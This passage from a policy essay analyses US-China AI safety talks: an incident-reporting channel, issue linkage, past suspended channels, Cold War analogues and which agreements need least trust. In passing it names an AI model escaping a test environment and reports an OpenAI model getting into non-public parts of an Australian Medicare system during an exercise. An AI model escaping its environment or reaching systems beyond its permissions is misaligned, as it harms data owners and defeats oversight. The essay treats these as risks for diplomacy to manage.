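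The incident channel also exists only as an agreement to set one up, which Bessent described in a November speech. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026) had raised the same questions in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the negotiators had run short of time in September and left the specifics to November. It wanted the two sides to define a major risk, then agree on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen to a government that failed to report. A penalty for not reporting would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy. Bessent has mentioned alerts but not penalties.

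Washington and Moscow partly solved this problem in 1971, when they signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Officers on both sides knew roughly what that meant. An "AI incident" is harder to define, because it could be a model escaping a test environment, a criminal using a Chinese or American model in a cyberattack, or a chatbot malfunctioning for a week.

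A government also has to learn of an incident before it can report it. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare reporting system during an internal exercise. Australia's government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If news from an American company takes three months to reach an ally, a hotline between Washington and Beijing will not be much faster unless companies have to report incidents to their own governments first.

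### When does joining subjects help?

Issue linkage means making a concession on one subject depend on another. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained in 1979 why it can create agreements that separate talks cannot. Suppose Washington would gain 6 and Beijing would lose 2 from a Chinese duty to report AI incidents, while Beijing would gain 5 and Washington would lose 3 from looser chip licensing. Neither proposal would pass alone, because one side would lose from it. Together they would leave each side 3 better off.

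In the Busan truce, the United States suspended its affiliates rule and China suspended its rare earth controls, and neither would have done so without the other. Trump also cut the fentanyl tariff in return for Chinese help against the drug trade.

Paul Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, tested whether offering trade concessions helped European states agree on military alliances between 1860 and 1945. Most studies of treaties look only at treaties that exist, so they cannot show whether an added offer made the difference. Poast included failed negotiations as well. He matched talks in which one side offered trade concessions with similar talks without such offers, and found that the offers substantially raised the chance of agreement.

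Poast's evidence applies only partly to AI. Governments that negotiate an alliance already share an enemy and want each other to be strong. Washington and Beijing want each other to be weaker, so a trade concession that strengthens the other side has a drawback that Poast's allies did not face. He also measured whether talks ended in a signature, which doesn't show whether a deal will last, because a deal's breadth can make it both easy to sign and easy to break.

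Suppose the US and China have three agreements, on tariffs, minerals and AI incidents, and each has an 80% chance of lasting the year. If the agreements are independent, 2.4 of them survive on average, and the chance of losing all three is under 1%. If the failure of any one ends the others, all three survive only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the average falls to about 1.5. Linkage also gives each side more to lose, so it should make each agreement sturdier. But to bring the average back to 2.4, it would have to raise each agreement's own chance of lasting from 80% to about 93%.

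Agreements are also at risk when one side values the subject more than the other does, because the side that cares less can suspend cooperation to punish something unrelated and lose little by it. If Washington badly wants an AI hotline and Beijing can do without one, Beijing can use the threat of suspending it as leverage in an unrelated dispute. China has used cooperation as leverage in this way before.

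### What happened to earlier channels?

On 5 August 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. China cancelled defence policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and calls between theatre commanders. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. These subjects were unrelated to Taiwan, except that military officers are more likely to need to talk to each other during a crisis there.

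The climate talks were the first to return, when Biden and Xi agreed in Bali in November 2022 to resume them, about five weeks after the first big package of US chip controls. The military channels were not restored until the two leaders met in California in November 2023, and the maritime safety meetings restarted only in April 2024.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, although the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008. China's defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way if one side refused to use it during a crisis.

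In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation in response to American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held one round, in November 2023. Beijing continued other nuclear contacts that suited its own interests. It gave Washington advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, and in November it joined the Lima statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

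All of these suspensions were over Taiwan, not trade or chips. The climate talks resumed despite the chip rules of October 2022, the Lima statement survived those of December 2024, and the conversation in Shenzhen took place despite the remote access rule. On 2 April 2025, the day Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, American and Chinese officers were meeting in Shanghai about safety at sea, and they finished the meeting the next day.

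The Geneva dialogue may be an exception, because it never had a second round. Chip controls may have been the reason, but the American election or a lack of interest could also explain it. The record is also short and biased toward survival, since agreements that require little give nobody much reason to break them. It still suggests that an arms sale to Taiwan is a greater danger to the AI dialogue than another chip rule. This fits Xi's warning to Trump in Shenzhen that mishandling Taiwan could bring major disruption to the whole relationship.

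One Cold War agreement held up much better during disputes over other issues. In the 1960s, Soviet and American warships harassed each other and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, avoid aiming guns or missile launchers at passing vessels and signal their manoeuvres. Officers met every year to review violations. The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983, when much other cooperation between the two governments stopped.

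Several features protected the agreement. It limited no weapons, so neither navy gave up strength. Violations happened in front of witnesses with cameras. The officers who ran it had their own ships at risk of collision, and they kept politicians and the press at a distance. Its rules also applied at sea even in years without a meeting.

The comparable US-China agreement, from 1998, was easy for Beijing to cancel because it mainly provides for meetings. An agreement can also stay formally in force during a dispute while one party ignores it. The two governments added rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, and those rules remained in effect throughout the break of 2022–23. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023.

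### Insulate, trade, or give up?

The best objection to keeping AI safety separate from other disputes is that the subjects overlap in practice. The same three officials negotiate tariffs, minerals and AI, the commerce ministry describes the dialogue as part of the trade mechanism, and chips are both the main object of the trade dispute and the main ingredient of AI. Some people would still keep the subjects apart, as Bessent did in November when he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But in the same interview he called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is hard to read as a description of a shared problem.

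Defenders of insulation can argue that AI and trade may be related subjects, as long as neither government makes one conditional on the other. Naval officers in 1972 were arguing about ships built to fight each other. September's list of eight results already has AI and trade as separate items, and the two armed forces agreed separately to finish a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups could help stop disputes from growing. Moving the incident channel to technical staff, with its own meeting dates, would have no drawbacks and would keep it open if the trade talks broke down in January.

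Others see room for a bargain in which China gets chips in exchange for commitments on safety, as in the worked example. This would give Beijing a reason to accept duties it would otherwise refuse. But Beijing could drop its commitments after the chips had shipped, and Washington couldn't take them back. Beijing also may not want the chips on offer. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200.

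Rented computing power avoids much of this problem, because a data centre operator can cut off a customer. Suppose access gives China a benefit of 1 a month and the safety commitment imposes a burden of 0.4 a month. Breaking the commitment for a month would avoid the burden of 0.4 but forfeit the next month's benefit of 1, so Beijing has reason to comply as long as it expects the arrangement to continue. It has no such reason in the last month, when there is no future access to lose. Two-month extensions, like those of the present truce, are therefore a poor basis for such a deal. The remote access rule gives Washington something to offer, since operators with Chinese tenants will need licences. But granting licences in return for safety commitments would weaken the rule's effect of denying China the chips, and would teach Beijing that it can get concessions from Washington for safety measures.

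Pessimists expect no lasting agreement. They can point to Kratsios, to Trump's remark in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, and to a November meeting that seems not to have happened. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way.

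Washington and Moscow signed limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, the same week as the naval agreement, while they were on opposite sides of a war in Vietnam. That counts against the pessimists' view, but they have a strong reply, which is that satellites could count missile silos and there is no way yet to count training runs. The pessimists are probably right about limits on AI development for the next few years, but they are wrong if they mean every kind of agreement, because several kinds need much less checking.

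### Which agreements need the least trust?

A government keeps an agreement without being trusted if cheating doesn't pay. Let g be what it would gain by cheating in secret, d the chance that the other side finds out, and l the loss if it does. Cheating fails to pay when:

d × l > g

Suppose a country gains g by cheating on an agreement and loses l if it is caught. If g is 10 and l is 15, the other side must be able to catch cheating two times in three to deter it. If g is 1 and l is still 15, one time in fifteen is enough. If g is zero or less, the agreement holds without verification.

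Part of l is trade that the other side could cut off, and each round of retaliation reduces that trade. If l fell from 15 to 5, an agreement with a g of 10 would fail even if detection were certain, while one with a g of 1 would need only a one-in-five chance of detection. Trade disputes should therefore break agreements roughly in order of g, highest first. The ranking below is a judgement and starts with the agreement that depends least on verification and trust.

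| Rank | Kind of agreement | Gain from cheating | Can the other side check? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human control of nuclear use | Little or none | Hardly at all | Affirmed in 2024 |
| 2 | Channel for AI incidents | Small, but larger if the incident is embarrassing | Partly, afterwards | Agreed in 2026, not known to be running |
| 3 | Advance notice of major releases or training runs | Moderate, because notice reveals plans | Releases yes, training runs poorly | None |
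| 4 | Limits on development | Very large | Only with intrusive monitoring | None |

The rule that humans must control nuclear launches is the most likely to survive, even though no country can inspect another's launch software. No leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so each would keep the rule even if the other broke it. The exception is a government that automates retaliation because it fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack. This makes the rule more fragile than it looks for China, which has fewer weapons.

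Bessent's wider rule about major military operations belongs much lower, somewhere between advance notice and limits on development. A side that lets machines decide may win a fast battle because it is quicker, so each side would be tempted to do so. The word "involved" could also describe an officer who presses a button every four seconds.

One could argue for putting the incident channel first, since sending a message commits nobody to anything, but the recipient would have to decide whether to believe the message during a dispute, when trust is low. A government that launched a cyberattack would claim it was an accident, just as a government that lost control of an AI system would. Logs, samples of the code and an agreed way to shut the system down would help the recipient judge the claim, because a guilty government would be slower to provide them.

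Advance notice works best when the other side can detect the event anyway. Washington and Moscow have notified each other of long-range missile launches since 1988, and satellites would detect a launch that either side failed to report. The release of an AI model is public, but a training run may look from outside like any other activity at a busy data centre, and a company that plans to keep its strongest model for internal use has no release to announce.

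Verifying limits on AI development would require inspectors in data centres or chips that report how they are being used, and the chip dispute interferes with both. If Beijing admitted American inspectors, it would be letting them look for smuggled hardware. Washington would have to check compliance against China's total number of chips, which outsiders can estimate only within a wide range. A Chinese developer could break a limit using undeclared chips, even if they were half of its stock, and the national total would still fall within that range.
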